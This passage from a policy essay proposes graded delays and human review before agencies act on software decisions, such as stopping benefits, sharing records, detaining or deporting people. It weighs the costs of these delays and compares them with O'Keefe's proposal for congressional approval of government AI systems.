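The table below applies the argument for delay to particular actions. It is a proposal, not existing law. The numbers of days are examples, and an agency should revise them as it learns how often its software is wrong and how quickly people notice the errors. Unlike Canada's four-step scale, the table uses reversibility to set how long an action waits and who checks it.

| Action | Rank | Form of delay | What ends it | Exception |
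|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an approved benefit | Readily reversible for a regular recipient | None | Not applicable | Bank details have just changed: hold for one day and confirm them |
| Stopping a benefit | Any of the three, depending on the household | 14 days' notice to the recipient, with staged release if software chose the cases | An official reads any reply and confirms the reason | Evidence of a stolen identity: freeze for three days, then lapse unless confirmed |
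| Taking back a payment from a solvent recipient | Reversible only by costly process | 30 days' notice to the recipient | An official answers any objections | Paid twice or to the wrong person: reverse at once |
| Dismissing an employee | Reversible only by costly process, while the post exists | 30 days' notice on full pay, with a daily cap on mass dismissals | A manager who knows her work confirms the stated reason | Security risk: paid leave |
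| Sending personal records to an enforcement agency | Never reversible once someone uses them | Two business days' notice to a court or independent reviewer | The reviewer confirms that the request meets the law's conditions | Threat to life: send the one record needed and tell the reviewer that day |
| Detaining someone | Never reversible | An official checks the evidence before the arrest, and the detention lapses after 48 hours unless confirmed | A judge confirms it | Immediate danger: arrest first, with the same 48-hour limit |
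| Deporting someone | Reversible only by costly process, or never | 14 days' notice with access to a lawyer, and a further two business days if she files a petition | A judge rules, or the time runs out | She asks to leave sooner, after independent advice |
| Restoring a benefit, deleting a wrongly disclosed file or releasing a detainee | Usually easier to correct than the original action | None | Not applicable | Seal one copy as evidence before deletion; a judge may briefly delay a dangerous person's release |

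The scheme deliberately delays only the action in each pair that is harder to undo. It delays stopping a benefit but not paying one, disclosing a file but not deleting the recipient's copy, and deporting someone but not releasing her. An agency that keeps an address private for two days can still send it on the third, but once it sends the address, it can't make the recipient forget it.

Giving notice before stopping a benefit can be expensive. Suppose an agency plans to stop 10,000 households' benefits of $300 a month, and 5% of the decisions are wrong. With 14 days' notice, the agency pays about $140 more to each of the 9,500 ineligible households, or $1.33 million in all. If 300 of the 500 eligible households reply in time, preventing each wrongful cutoff costs about $4,400, less whatever the agency later recovers. That is good value if it keeps a household from losing its home, but not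 if it only spares it a two-week wait for back pay. An agency could therefore give longer notice to households that depend entirely on the benefit and shorter notice to the rest.

Release is also risky, since a freed detainee may disappear or hurt someone. A judge should be able to delay a release when officials have evidence of that danger. Without such evidence, keeping someone in a cell for another night does certain harm to prevent harm that probably won't happen.

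### A fraud alert and a prisoner who wants to leave

Suppose that on a Friday evening software flags 2,000 pensions that are about to be paid into bank accounts opened that week. If staff had to give 14 days' notice before stopping a payment, a thief could collect the money first. The scheme instead allows a three-day freeze, during which staff call each pensioner on the number she gave before the bank details changed. At ten minutes a call, this takes about 333 hours, or 14 people working for three days. Pensioners who confirm the new account are paid that day, and those who know nothing about it are paid into the old one.

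Some pensioners won't answer. If the freeze then lapses, the agency may pay a thief, but if it continues, a pensioner in hospital may miss her rent. An independent official could extend the freeze once, based on evidence about her account, while the agency offers her an emergency payment in person. The agency should not repeat Michigan's practice of treating silence as evidence of fraud.

The exception therefore works for this alert only if the agency has staff working at the weekend. An agency that can't make the calls will be tempted to freeze everything and sort it out later.

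Suppose ICE is holding a man who has lost his case and wants to go home to Honduras. Fourteen days' notice would keep him in a cell for two more weeks to protect a right he doesn't want to use. He should be able to waive the notice. But he may be asking to leave only because he can't bear detention any longer, and people may later dispute whether he agreed to go, as they did in the case of Jose Eliezer Martinez-Andino. An independent lawyer should therefore speak to him privately and record his choice before he boards the plane.

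If a detained man wants to fight his deportation, ICE can release him while he waits or, if he is too dangerous to release, a court can hear his case sooner. Skipping the check before deportation would shorten his detention, but it could send him somewhere he'll be tortured.

### Approving the system instead of the action

Each of these delays applies to a single action or batch. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a check before the government starts using the software. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and ban AI in them by default. To use an AI system in one of these cases, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal covering the technology, test results, safeguards, permitted users and permitted changes.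 Congress could then amend the proposal and approve it by passing an ordinary law.

The idea resembles Senate confirmation of senior officials. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system could do most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head. Congress can't write rules in advance for every design decision, but it can examine a particular system. He would exempt testing and relatively low-risk classes of software, possibly including "narrow" AI. Employees and vendors who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

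O'Keefe would choose the protected uses partly by whether "after-the-fact remedies are limited", which is close to ranking them by residual harm. But the two approaches catch different problems. His main example is a system that combines government and commercial data to find crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to pursue political opponents and ignore allies. Holding each warrant for two days would not reveal this, because every warrant might be justified by real evidence. The abuse is in the cases the system never opens, and nobody is notified of those. Congress could examine the design and require reports on whom the system selects.

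Congressional approval of a system would not catch mistakes in individual cases. A system that Congress had tested thoroughly could still confuse two people with the same name, and only someone reviewing that case would notice. O'Keefe's ban covers AI, so it would probably miss simpler software such as the IRS's matching script or Robodebt's averaging, and it would leave out many agencies. A delay that depends on the action would apply to a deportation whether a chatbot, a script or an official had selected the person.

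O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems, and he proposes a new research office to give members of both parties technical advice. A vote could still take months, which would be reasonable for a nationwide surveillance system but absurd for a tool that sorts forms. A delay instead applies to every action, so the total burden grows as an agency acts more often.

Congress could make delays a condition of approval. O'Keefe suggests that Congress could let a deployment grow in stages, set an expiry date, and cancel the approval if the government ignored a required safeguard. A hold on each arrest or disclosure could be one such safeguard.

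Either approach can fail if the executive branch decides what counts as an emergency and also controls the software. Officials could label every case urgent, or an engineer could change a 14-day hold to zero. Legal protection alone doesn't prevent this. A Maryland judge found that the government had wrongly deported at least 84 asylum seekers protected by a court settlement (Law360, *Md. Judge Extends Asylum Deal Over 84 Wrongful Removals*). In September 2026 an appeals court was still considering whether a judge could investigate officials for possible contempt over the previous year's deportation flights to El Salvador (News From The States, *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights*, 2026). Emergency exceptions should therefore expire quickly and go to a court within a day. For the most harmful actions, the software could also require a release code from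 someone outside the agency, such as a court clerk, though the people who run the software might still find a way around it.
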